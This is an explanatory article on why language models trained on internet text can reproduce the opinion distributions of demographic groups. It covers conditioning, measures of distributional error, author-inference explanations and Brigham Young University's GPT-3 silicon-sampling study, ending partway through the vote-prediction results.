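# Why language models trained on internet text can approximate the opinions of communities and demographic groups

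## What does it mean for a language model to approximate a group's opinions?

Since about 2022, social scientists have been putting survey questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model a short description of a person (for example, a 62-year-old Protestant woman who votes Republican), add a question from a real poll and record the answer. Over many runs, the model's answers often split among the options in roughly the same proportions as those of real people who fit the description. This ability appeared in models trained only to predict text, most of it from the internet. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) still treated the reason as an open question in October 2026.

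### How a language model produces text

A language model is, in mathematical terms, a conditional probability distribution. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, the Brigham Young University study that started much of this research, illustrate the idea with the words "Can you come". After them "home" is a likely token and "bananas" an unlikely one; change "come" to "eat" and the order reverses. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and computes a new distribution for the next place. Two runs from the same opening can therefore end differently. (Users can also make the program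 take the likeliest token every time, which removes the chance element.)

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Many developers keep that collection secret, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Olmo 3*. It contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and most of the rest from academic papers and computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04 per cent. The team kept only English web pages, removed spam and duplicates, and gave extra weight to science and software. The opinions in the collection are those of people who write publicly in English, on pages that got through the filters, and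 these people are far from a representative sample of the population.

A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers usually do this by supplying dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjusting the model until the assistant's replies are more helpful and accurate (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). For the larger Olmo 3 model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-training matters a good deal for opinions, as a later section explains.

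Researchers steer either kind of model by conditioning, which means putting text before the answer to influence it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gave base models the opening of an interview in which the participant, asked about politics, replies "I am a Democrat." The interviewer then asks about household finances, and the model supplies the reply. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) also tried other wordings, including an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. A set of respondents simulated this way, each based on the traits of a real or possible person, is called a silicon sample.

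### Everyone's answers and one group's answers

Researchers compare a group's response distribution with a model's. A response distribution is the share of answers that each option of a question receives. For example, if all 1,000 adults in a hypothetical town were asked whether shops should open on Sundays, the town's response distribution would be the share who chose each option.

| | Adults | Yes | No |
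|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly churchgoers | 400 | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 600 | 80% | 20% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 64% | 36% |

The bottom row is the marginal distribution, which covers everyone's answers. Each row above it is a conditional distribution, which covers the answers of one group. The marginal is the average of the conditionals, weighted by group size (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64).

A model can match the town's overall opinion without learning what each group thinks. If it answered "yes" 64 per cent of the time whatever description came first, it would match the town perfectly but have learned nothing about churchgoers. A model can also learn both groups' views perfectly and still fail to match the town overall. If churchgoers wrote only a tenth of what the town puts online, such a model would answer "yes" 76 per cent of the time when given no description.

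Internet users are not a representative sample of the population, but Argyle and colleagues get around this by splitting the problem in two. They write V for votes and B for backstories, the descriptions of people that go into the prompt. A national survey supplies P(B), the mix of backstories in the population, so the model has to supply only P(V|B), how people with a given backstory vote. If the model estimates P(V|B) well, the unrepresentative sample no longer matters. We therefore need to explain how the model can do this. During training, it must have learned demographic correlations, statistical links between a trait such as age, religion or party and an opinion or a way of writing.

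### Getting a distribution out of a model

Pollsters get their distribution by counting people. Researchers have three main ways to get one from a model, and the results can differ badly.

One way to estimate a model's distribution of answers is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100 free-text replies to each question, without showing the model any options, and had a second model sort the replies into the poll's categories. The second model agreed with a human annotator 74 per cent of the time, so the sorting adds some error. As a shortcut, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had the model write out a string of 30 answers in a single response.

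Another method avoids sampling. Before answering, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "A", "B" and the other answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the answer letters, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. This takes a single run and gives the same distribution as an unlimited number of sampled one-letter answers.

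Researchers can also ask the model for percentages. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the question is how much people trust vaccines, and the reply takes the form [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05], meaning that 70 per cent answer "a lot", 20 per cent answer "somewhat", and 5 per cent choose each of the two lower options.

The percentages a model states can differ widely from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Meister and colleagues put the bias of a coin in the prompt and had the model simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from that bias, while its stated percentages and its strings of 30 flips came much closer. Ignorance cannot explain the gap, since the right number was in the prompt. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found the same problem with opinions. On the World Values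 Survey, a long-running international poll, stated percentages and option probabilities disagreed about the most popular answer on 37 per cent of questions, averaged over three models. The option probabilities were also concentrated on one or two answers. Their entropy, a measure that rises as answers spread more evenly, averaged only 0.17 to 0.51, compared with 0.77 for real respondents and 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages.

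"The model matches the group" is therefore an incomplete claim until one knows how the researchers got their numbers. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in the field comes from mixing up two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as single members of the group and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model directly what share of the group would give each answer. Emulation is closer to acting and estimation to a quiz on public opinion, and a person might easily be good at the quiz and hopeless on stage. (In their tests base models were the better emulators and assistants generally the better estimators.)

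### How large is the error?

Two measures dominate. Total variation distance takes the difference between two distributions on each option, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

Here H(i) is the share of humans who choose option i and M(i) is the model's share. The invented churchgoers split 60/40 against Sunday opening. If a model conditioned as a churchgoer splits 75/25, the differences are 0.15 and 0.15, the sum is 0.30 and the distance is 0.15. This means 15 of every 100 model answers would have to switch options to match the churchgoers' split. The sum is halved because it counts each of those answers twice, as a surplus on one option and a shortage on the other.

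The weakness of total variation is that it treats all wrong options alike. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a question with answers running from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Suppose every human answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" both score 1, the worst possible, although the "fair amount" model is plainly nearer. Wasserstein distance repairs this by counting how many steps along the scale the misplaced answers have to travel. For a question with K ordered options it is

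W = Σ |(H(1) + … + H(i)) − (M(1) + … + M(i))|, for i from 1 to K − 1

On a four-option scale, "A fair amount" is one step from the first option and "Not at all" is three steps from it. Santurkar and colleagues convert the distance W into an alignment score, 1 − W/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The two models would score 0.67 and 0.

Either number is hard to interpret without a baseline. In tests by Meister and colleagues, spreading the answers evenly over all the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, gave an average total variation of 0.363. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages. When the researchers read its option probabilities instead, it scored 0.550, much worse than the even spread.

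### Matching a group is not predicting a person

Matching a group's distribution of answers can conflict with predicting each member's answer. Suppose 60 per cent of the town's 400 churchgoers would answer "no", and a model assigns each of them an answer at random with 60/40 odds. Its distribution will be about right, with a total variation near zero, but it will give the correct answer for only about 52 per cent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Answering "no" for every churchgoer would be correct 60 per cent of the time but would get the distribution badly wrong.

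*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes the same point by showing that shuffling a model's predictions among respondents leaves the distribution unchanged but removes all accuracy about individuals. In four public datasets, one of them containing the Brigham Young team's predictions, models accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the variation in how people departed from the average answer. Predicting the average for everybody did better than the models in all four. The departures were not mostly noise, since 61 per cent of the variation persisted in the one dataset where people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

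In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey, a standard poll of American attitudes. Models that gave a probability for each option came very close to the overall distribution of answers. But none of the four models predicted individual answers better than a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table was right 59 per cent of the time.

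None of this refutes Argyle and colleagues, who wrote from the start that their claim did not extend to simulating a specific individual. But it does make models' success with groups less puzzling. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) attributes their success with distributions to the "compressibility of group-level patterns", meaning that a fairly small set of links between identity and judgement may be enough to reproduce them. A model with the right links has learned something about churchgoers as a group, but may still be of very little use for predicting the opinions of a particular churchgoer.

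### Four candidate explanations

One explanation, called author inference, is that a model infers what kind of person is writing and predicts what such a person would write next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of this idea, and Marks and colleagues hold that continuing a web forum discussion requires simulating the people in it. If this is right, a model's answers should match a group's even on questions that no pollster has asked, and indirect clues about the writer, such as a turn of phrase, should shift the answers much as naming the group does.

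Under the recall of reports explanation, the model repeats poll results and commentary about groups that were in its training text. If so, accuracy should be highest for groups and questions that are polled often, and lower for obscure communities and for opinions formed after the training text ends. Many tests cannot rule this explanation out. For example, Grief-Albert and colleagues used a Pew Research Center poll from September 2019, but their models' training text runs into 2024 and 2025, so it could include the poll's results.

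Outsider description means that the model reproduces what others say about a group, including stereotypes. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) argues that a text that names an identity may or may not be written by a member of that group. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, add that a prompt describing a 40-year-old Hispanic man could make the output more like a blog post about race. If this explanation is right, the model should exaggerate differences between groups, understate differences within them, and give answers closer to what outsiders think of the group than to what members think of themselves.

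An apparent match between a model's answers and a group's may be a measurement artefact, meaning that it comes from the test method and not from anything the model has learned. If so, the match should shrink when researchers shuffle the options, as in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), or compare the model with a simple baseline. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how close their answers were to the percentages an Olmo model gave when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options and a guess that gives every option the same percentage comes close to them.

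These explanations can all be true at once. A model might learn its figures on abortion from published polls and a hobby forum's opinions from the members' own posts, while lenient scoring makes both approximations look more accurate than they are. The explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart on famous questions about well-known groups, because the members, the polls and the stereotype all agree, for example that Democrats favour stricter gun laws. Evidence that distinguishes the explanations has to come from cases where these sources disagree.

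## Why would predicting internet text teach a model who believes what?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text without being given a separate list of social groups and their opinions. It can learn how opinions correlate with demographics only if the text contains those correlations in some form and picking them up improves its predictions.

### Traces of the author

People reveal a lot about themselves when they write. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, collected 15.4 million Facebook status updates from about 75,000 volunteers who had stated their age and gender, most of whom had also taken a personality test. Earlier studies had mostly counted words from lists drawn up by psychologists, but this one searched all commonly used words, phrases and topics for those that correlated with a trait. Some of the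 results are obvious, such as people who live at high altitude writing about "the mountains". Others would be hard to guess, such as men putting "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" more often than women put it before "husband" or "boyfriend". From such features, a fairly simple statistical program guessed the gender of volunteers it had not seen before with 91.9 per cent accuracy (62 per cent of the sample were women). Its age estimates correlated with real ages at 0.84, but its personality estimates correlated with test scores at only 0.31 to 0.42.

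Most of these links are faint, so finding them takes many writers. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated their gender analysis on random subsets, they found no significant features among 50 people, 7 among 500, 1,489 among 5,000 and 13,152 among 50,000. A pretraining collection of several trillion tokens is large enough to contain these links many times over, though it lacks the labels that the volunteers supplied.

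Language models can profile authors without being trained to do so. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes of each writer, such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. In one example, a commuter complains about "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The test was easier than profiling typical writers, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, supplied the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, and dropped those they were unsure of. Their test with anonymised text is more informative. After a commercial tool had deleted the place names, ages, organisations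 and dates it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

Political party is more closely tied to opinion than birthplace is. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models guess the political alignment of 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and of 1,992 Reddit users whom they labelled by their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They excluded all comments from those two forums. They scored the guesses by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect guessing would score 1. From a single text, GPT-4o scored only 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. The Reddit score rose to 0.799 when they used only texts on non-political subjects, kept only the guesses in which the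 model had expressed most confidence, and pooled those guesses for each user.

Conventional classifiers trained on the same data reached at most 0.612 and 0.579 for single texts. GPT-4o did slightly better without such training, which suggests that it had already learned the associations. Some of these are cultural. The model was confident about texts that mentioned "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift" and unsure about those that mentioned "penny" or "car". It was also confident about texts containing "abortion", which both parties' supporters used about equally often, so it must also have used the surrounding words.

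Some traits are less visible in text. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested podcast transcripts, which keep a speaker's words but not the voice. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common; 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. Two models scored between 0.25 and 0.29 when judging whether transcripts from different episodes came from the same speaker. They did worse at judging whether two speakers were of the same sex, scoring 0.38 and 0.42 in one collection, and were close to chance at judging whether two speakers were of similar age. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple classifiers could detect sensitive attributes in Reddit comments, but that the signal varied a good deal between forums.

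Groups also differ in what they choose to write about. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, examined 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people whose traits were known from a survey. News and social issues made up 15.3 per cent of posts by 18- to 24-year-olds and 48.7 per cent of those by people aged 65 and over. A model that learned only to predict the subject of the next post would therefore learn something about age.

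### Speaking for oneself, describing others, reporting polls

A model can learn about opinions from traces like these when people write on their own behalf. Pretraining data also includes text in which people describe others and text that reports polls. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, a nurse might write on a forum that she has voted to strike, a columnist might write that nurses are itching for a fight, and a newspaper might report that 62 per cent of nurses back the strike. The model is trained to predict the tokens in all three, but it learns something different from each. The nurse's post is one data point, and a model can learn a percentage from posts like hers only by training on thousands of them. The column contains the columnist's idea of nurses, while the newspaper report gives the percentage directly.

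These three kinds of text correspond to author inference, outsider description and recall of reports. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech voting, argues that published reports are important because every Czech parliamentary election produces thousands of articles that explicitly connect voters' traits to their choices. It concludes that models did not have to work out the connection and "needed only to compress it". This is plausible for national elections, which journalists cover in detail, but much less plausible for the opinions of a group that no polling company has surveyed, such as a knitting forum.

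First-hand and second-hand evidence about a group's beliefs are hard to separate in practice. A single sentence on a conservative forum is often first-hand evidence about conservatives and second-hand evidence about liberals. Developers' inventories of training data do not help much, since they usually sort text by source (news, books, forums) and not by whether the writers belong to the groups they discuss.

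### Who writes the text used in pretraining

Most of the text comes from web pages. *AboutMe* (2024) used websites' "about" pages to identify who ran them, and found that most belonged to organisations. Most of the individuals had creative or media-related jobs, and a large proportion of the sites were connected to places in the United States. A photographer's portfolio or a plumbing company's home page contains little about abortion or taxes, so text that expresses opinions must come disproportionately from news, blogs and forums.

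Filtering narrows the range of writers further. *AboutMe* lists the quality filters that developers have used. Several score a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books, pages that Wikipedia cites, or pages that Reddit users link to. With the last kind of filter, Reddit users' tastes affect which other pages a model is trained on, even if the training data contains no Reddit comments.

The share of forum text in training data varies because developers choose different mixtures. *OPT* (2022) describes a collection of roughly 180 billion tokens that combined a subset of Reddit conversations with books, news and web pages. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building such collections, lists 59.1 billion tokens under "Reddit + others" and 94.2 billion from a large news archive. Web crawls can also include forum threads, but nobody counts those separately.

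How developers prepare these threads affects what a model can learn from them. *OPT* kept only the longest chain of replies in each thread. *Data, Data Everywhere* replaced usernames with random strings but kept the speakers in each conversation distinguishable, so a model trained on its data can connect a person's remarks within a thread but not across forums. *Data, Data Everywhere* also removed conversations that an automatic scorer rated as toxic, which may have removed some groups' arguments more than others'.

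Some internet text isn't written by people. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of how individual writers vary their style, notes that bots produce a large amount of Reddit's content, so the study had to use the remaining accounts.

### The mixture formula

Suppose that each text comes from one of several groups of writers, and that the model sees the text but not the group. The probability of the next token is then the sum, over all groups, of the probability that this group is writing and also produces this token:

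p(next | context) = Σ p(next, group | context)

The product rule of probability splits each term into two factors:

p(next | context) = Σ p(group | context) · p(next | group, context)

The first factor is a judgement about who is writing, given the text so far. The second is what that group tends to write next. This is an identity and not a theory of how neural networks operate: it holds for any text with a hidden source. Bayes' rule supplies the first factor:

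p(group | context) = p(context | group) · p(group) / p(context)

In words, a group becomes more likely when the text so far is more typical of it than of the others.

Take an invented case with two forums, one for cyclists and one for drivers, that contribute equally many posts. The phrase "close pass" (a car overtaking a bicycle with too little room) occurs in 6 of every 1,000 posts by cyclists and in 1 of every 1,000 by drivers. Lower speed limits have the support of 80 per cent of the cyclists and 30 per cent of the drivers. A post contains the phrase and is about to state a view on speed limits. The probability that it comes from the cyclists' forum is

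(0.5 × 0.006) / (0.5 × 0.006 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

If the phrase reveals nothing about the writer's view beyond which forum the post came from, the predicted support is

6/7 × 80% + 1/7 × 30% ≈ 73%.

Without the phrase, the best prediction would have been the average of the two forums, 55 per cent.

Training favours the better prediction because it measures the error for each token as −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to it. This error, in bits, is large when the model is confident and wrong. For posts that contain "close pass", a model that always predicts 55 per cent support has an average error of 0.94 bits on the stated view. Predicting 73 per cent reduces this to 0.84, the lowest error possible with a fixed percentage. Training therefore tends to strengthen the link between "close pass" and speed limits, even though no one has told the model about cyclists.

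If the post contains a second expression that also favours cyclists by six to one, and the two expressions occur independently within each forum, the odds become 36 to 1 and the predicted support rises to 79 per cent. More text supplies more clues, which is why GPT-4o did so much better with a Reddit user's whole output than with a single text. The same reasoning suggests why conditioning could work. A prompt that opens with "I cycle to work every day" makes it nearly certain that the writer is a cyclist, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the second factor, the opinions of cyclists. That factor is P(V|B), which Argyle and colleagues need a model to supply.

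A model could get the same 73 per cent without any notion of a cyclist by linking the phrase directly to the opinion, which would be simpler for one phrase and one opinion. But suppose that 1,000 expressions distinguish cyclists from drivers and that the two groups disagree on 1,000 questions. Linking every expression directly to every opinion takes a million connections, whereas linking each expression and each opinion to a shared internal record of who is probably writing takes 2,000. The shared record also lets a model connect an expression with an opinion even if the two never occurred together in training. Storing something like a group therefore helps a network of limited size, although the formula does not require it.

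Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a formal model of this kind, in which the context determines some hidden yes-or-no properties and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male, so "king" and "queen" both remain possible. They proved, for simplified versions of the training problem, that next-token prediction pushes a network to represent each hidden property as a consistent direction in its internal numbers, so the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Networks they trained on simulated data showed the same pattern. The hidden properties here are concepts, not groups of authors, and the proofs assume that each next token reveals every property exactly, which is far from true of real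 posts.

### Language models as models of agents

Andreas applied this reasoning directly to authors, starting with an experiment small enough to check completely. It used an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each article has a single author and consists of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them to predict the next token, with no labels for author type.

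Of the articles the trained network generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent were consistent with a B author, and the other 36 per cent could only have come from an O author. This is close to the one-third shares in the training data. A model that had learned only the overall frequency of each statement would have mixed A and B statements freely in every article, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time. It had learned the types because an author's type helps predict the next statement.

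Andreas then describes the internet as a much larger encyclopedia of this sort. People with various beliefs and desires form intentions to communicate and turn these into text, but the training data preserves only the text. Because these people disagree, a model trained on all their writing has no single set of beliefs, but it can represent the beliefs of whoever seems to be writing a particular document. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must infer what else a person who believes this would believe, even though hardly anyone whose writing is in the training data believes it.

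This account also explains how a model can produce a distribution of answers. Each token the model samples narrows down who could be writing, and later tokens have to fit that author, so the author is settled during writing rather than beforehand. If the prompt leaves the author's views open, separate runs can settle on different authors, much as the small network produced A articles in one run and B articles in another. Over many runs, the share of answers expressing each view should then reflect that view's share in the training text.

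The evidence Andreas cites from real text is suggestive, but it concerns simpler properties than religion or party. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network learned to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high value made the network generate favourable reviews, and fixing it at a low value produced hostile ones. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 per cent of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, and 58 per cent were true when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20 per cent were true.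 None of the prompts contained facts about the questions, so the differences must have come from the kind of author or document each prompt implied.

Andreas cautiously describes the findings as narrow slices of belief and intention that are useful for specific tasks. The toy encyclopedia was also an unusually easy case, with three types of author in equal numbers and no topics, irony or changes of mind to complicate the text. It shows that next-token prediction can be enough to teach a network about hidden authors. Experiments on real models are needed to find out how much of this happens with trillions of tokens of untidy text.

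### Limits of the argument

Learning about a group may reduce a model's prediction error very little. In the invented case, "close pass" appears in 3.5 of every 1,000 posts and reduces the error by about 0.1 bits each time, or 0.0003 bits per post on average. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts reduces it far more. The reduction is even smaller for a group that writes little or whose members' views differ only slightly from everyone else's, and a model of limited size may never learn those views. The results of Staab and colleagues are consistent with this. The version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion adjustable internal numbers identified 51 per cent of attributes correctly, and the version with 70 billion identified 66 per cent. But larger models are better at most things, so the difference may have another cause.

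A model may also learn a different hidden variable from the one a social scientist has in mind. Andreas notes that when nothing in the training data labels a hidden variable, a model often learns the wrong values for it. Training to reduce prediction error favours any division of texts that helps prediction, and a division by forum, topic or formality may help more than one by age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 90 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 did so in 81 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 did so in only 8 per cent. The study used only three texts, chosen because they ran against expectation, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The mistake follows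 from the mixture formula if formal writing usually comes from older people. A model could therefore make good predictions about formal writers but poor ones about middle-aged people.

The hidden group in the formula need not be the group the text discusses. A text about cyclists may come from a cyclist, a columnist who dislikes cyclists, or a polling company, and the sum includes all of these. A prompt that names an identity may well lead the model to imitate an outsider such as the columnist, because authors seldom state their identity in their own posts.

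The traces themselves are getting weaker. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to recognise authors' traits and then had language models polish the same texts. The meaning hardly changed, but the traits became harder to detect:

| Trait | Original text (F1) | After AI rewriting (F1) | Random guessing (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
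| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

The classifiers too often labeled people whose texts had been rewritten as Democrats, men or older people. Training data from after 2022 will include more and more of this polished prose, in which a Republican's post may look a little more like a Democrat's.

The most serious limit is that the training text leaves out people who do not post. The survey that Argyle and colleagues use corrects for having too few churchgoers in the text, but not for differences in views between churchgoers who post and those who do not. In the previous section's hypothetical town, 40 per cent of the 400 churchgoers favoured Sunday opening. Suppose that only 40 of them write online and that 70 per cent of these are in favour. A model that learned perfectly from their posts would put churchgoers' support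 at 70 per cent, and no reweighting of the prompts would bring it down to 40. A churchgoer who writes every day also has far more influence on the model than one who writes once a year, because training counts posts rather than people.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own data, which came from people more willing than average to reveal their politics. A model can't learn what the silent members of a group think from posts alone. If its estimate for churchgoers still matches a representative survey, either the churchgoers who post happen to resemble those who don't, or the model has learned about churchgoers from other kinds of text, such as published polls.

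## What did the Brigham Young University study find in GPT-3?

Three political scientists and three computer scientists at Brigham Young University made the first extensive comparison between a language model's answers and those of people in national surveys. They studied GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion adjustable internal numbers, and its training text ends in 2019. The team posted the study online in 2022, and the journal *Political Analysis* published it in February 2023.

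### One model, many biases

Argyle and colleagues argued that language models "do not contain just one bias, but many". Most earlier work had treated bias as a single property of the whole model, such as a tendency to write unkindly about women, and looked for ways to reduce it. On Argyle and colleagues' view, GPT-3 learned biases for and against many groups from many kinds of writers, and the opening of the prompt determines which of them appear in its output. Hostility to Republicans is a flaw in the answer to a neutral question, but it may accurately reflect a committed Democrat's views when GPT-3 is prompted to write as one.

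They call this kind of accuracy algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. For example, if churchgoers in a real survey are more conservative than other people by some margin, simulated churchgoers should be more conservative by a similar margin. Both the concept and the mixture formula rest on the assumption that GPT-3's text comes from a combination of many distributions rather than a single one.

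Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

1. *Social science Turing test.* People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. *Backward continuity.* Someone who reads only the answer can work out key facts about the simulated person, such as their party.
3. *Forward continuity.* The answer follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
4. *Pattern correspondence.* The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

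The team asked for repeated support for these criteria across datasets, measures and groups, and set no pass mark for any of them. Some of the criteria are much easier to meet than others. A crude caricature of a Republican would easily meet backward continuity, because a caricature makes the party more obvious, and it might well meet forward continuity too. Pattern correspondence is harder to meet because it compares the model's answers with measurements of real people.

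### Swapping in a real population

Silicon sampling, as the first section explained, takes the mix of backstories, P(B), from a real survey and only the votes for a given backstory, P(V|B), from the model. Together they give the overall prediction:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

where the sum runs over all backstories. Suppose a candidate has the support of 10 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, and the first group wrote 70 per cent of the training text. Without a description, the model would predict 34 per cent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90). If the two groups are equally large in the electorate, the right figure is 50 per cent, and silicon sampling gets there by keeping the 10 and the 90 and changing the weights to 50/50.

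Argyle and colleagues turned each survey participant's answers into a short first-person description and ran GPT-3 on it. The simulated sample therefore had the same mix of ages, races and parties as the real one, so they did not have to compute any weights. Two of their three studies used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a leading academic survey of American voters.

Changing the weights cannot correct the model's picture of each group, so the team set out to test P(V|B).

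### Study 1: what partisans call each other

Study 1 started from a survey that Rothschild and colleagues published in 2019, in which Americans listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. In *Supplementary Materials*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues explain how they built a backstory for each of 2,107 participants. Short sentences gave the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, with anyone from 40 to 60 described as "old" and anyone over 60 as "very old". The last sentence introduced a list of four words for GPT-3 to fill in. Writing as a rich, white, strongly Republican man, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Writing as a rich Hispanic man who was a strong Democrat, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic".

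The team then hired 2,873 people through an online survey company to judge 7,675 lists, 3,592 written by people and 4,083 by GPT-3. The judges thought that a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also rated the content of the two sets similarly. They saw personality traits in 72.6 per cent of the human lists and 66.8 per cent of GPT-3's, and called 38.6 per cent of the human lists and 39.9 per cent of GPT-3's extreme.

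Four words give a judge little information, so this near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The judges' guesses about the writer's party are more informative. Choosing from three options, they were correct for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's (60.1 and 52.8 in Argyle and colleagues' preprint), compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-3's lists therefore contained signs of the party in the backstory, but fainter ones than the human lists. If GPT-3 had simply exaggerated partisan stereotypes, as the outsider description explanation predicts, the party should have been easier to guess from its lists than from the human ones. But a few garbled or off-topic answers could also have made the party harder to guess, so this result is only mild evidence against that explanation.

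The task was also a favourable one for a model trained on internet text, since partisans describe their opponents online all the time.

### Study 2: votes in three elections

The backstories for Study 2 had up to ten elements: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. Each ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The team took GPT-3's probabilities for the next token, added up those for tokens that meant the same candidate (such as "Donald", "Trump" and "TRUMP"), and rescaled the totals to sum to one.

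GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 for 2012, 0.432 for 2016 and 0.472 for 2020. The shares of survey participants who voted Republican were 0.404, 0.477 and 0.412. GPT-3 slightly underestimated the Republican vote in the first two elections and overestimated it by six points in the third.

An average can be accurate even when the estimates for every group in it are wrong, so Argyle and colleagues also compared votes person by person. They counted a GPT-3 probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote and compared it with the vote the participant had reported. Their main measure was tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for two yes-or-no variables. It assumes that each vote reflects a hidden leaning towards one party, that these leanings have a bell-shaped distribution, and that the vote records only which side of a threshold the leaning falls on. It uses the table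 of matching and mismatched votes to estimate how strongly the two leanings correlate. Zero means they are unrelated, and 1 means that one determines the other.

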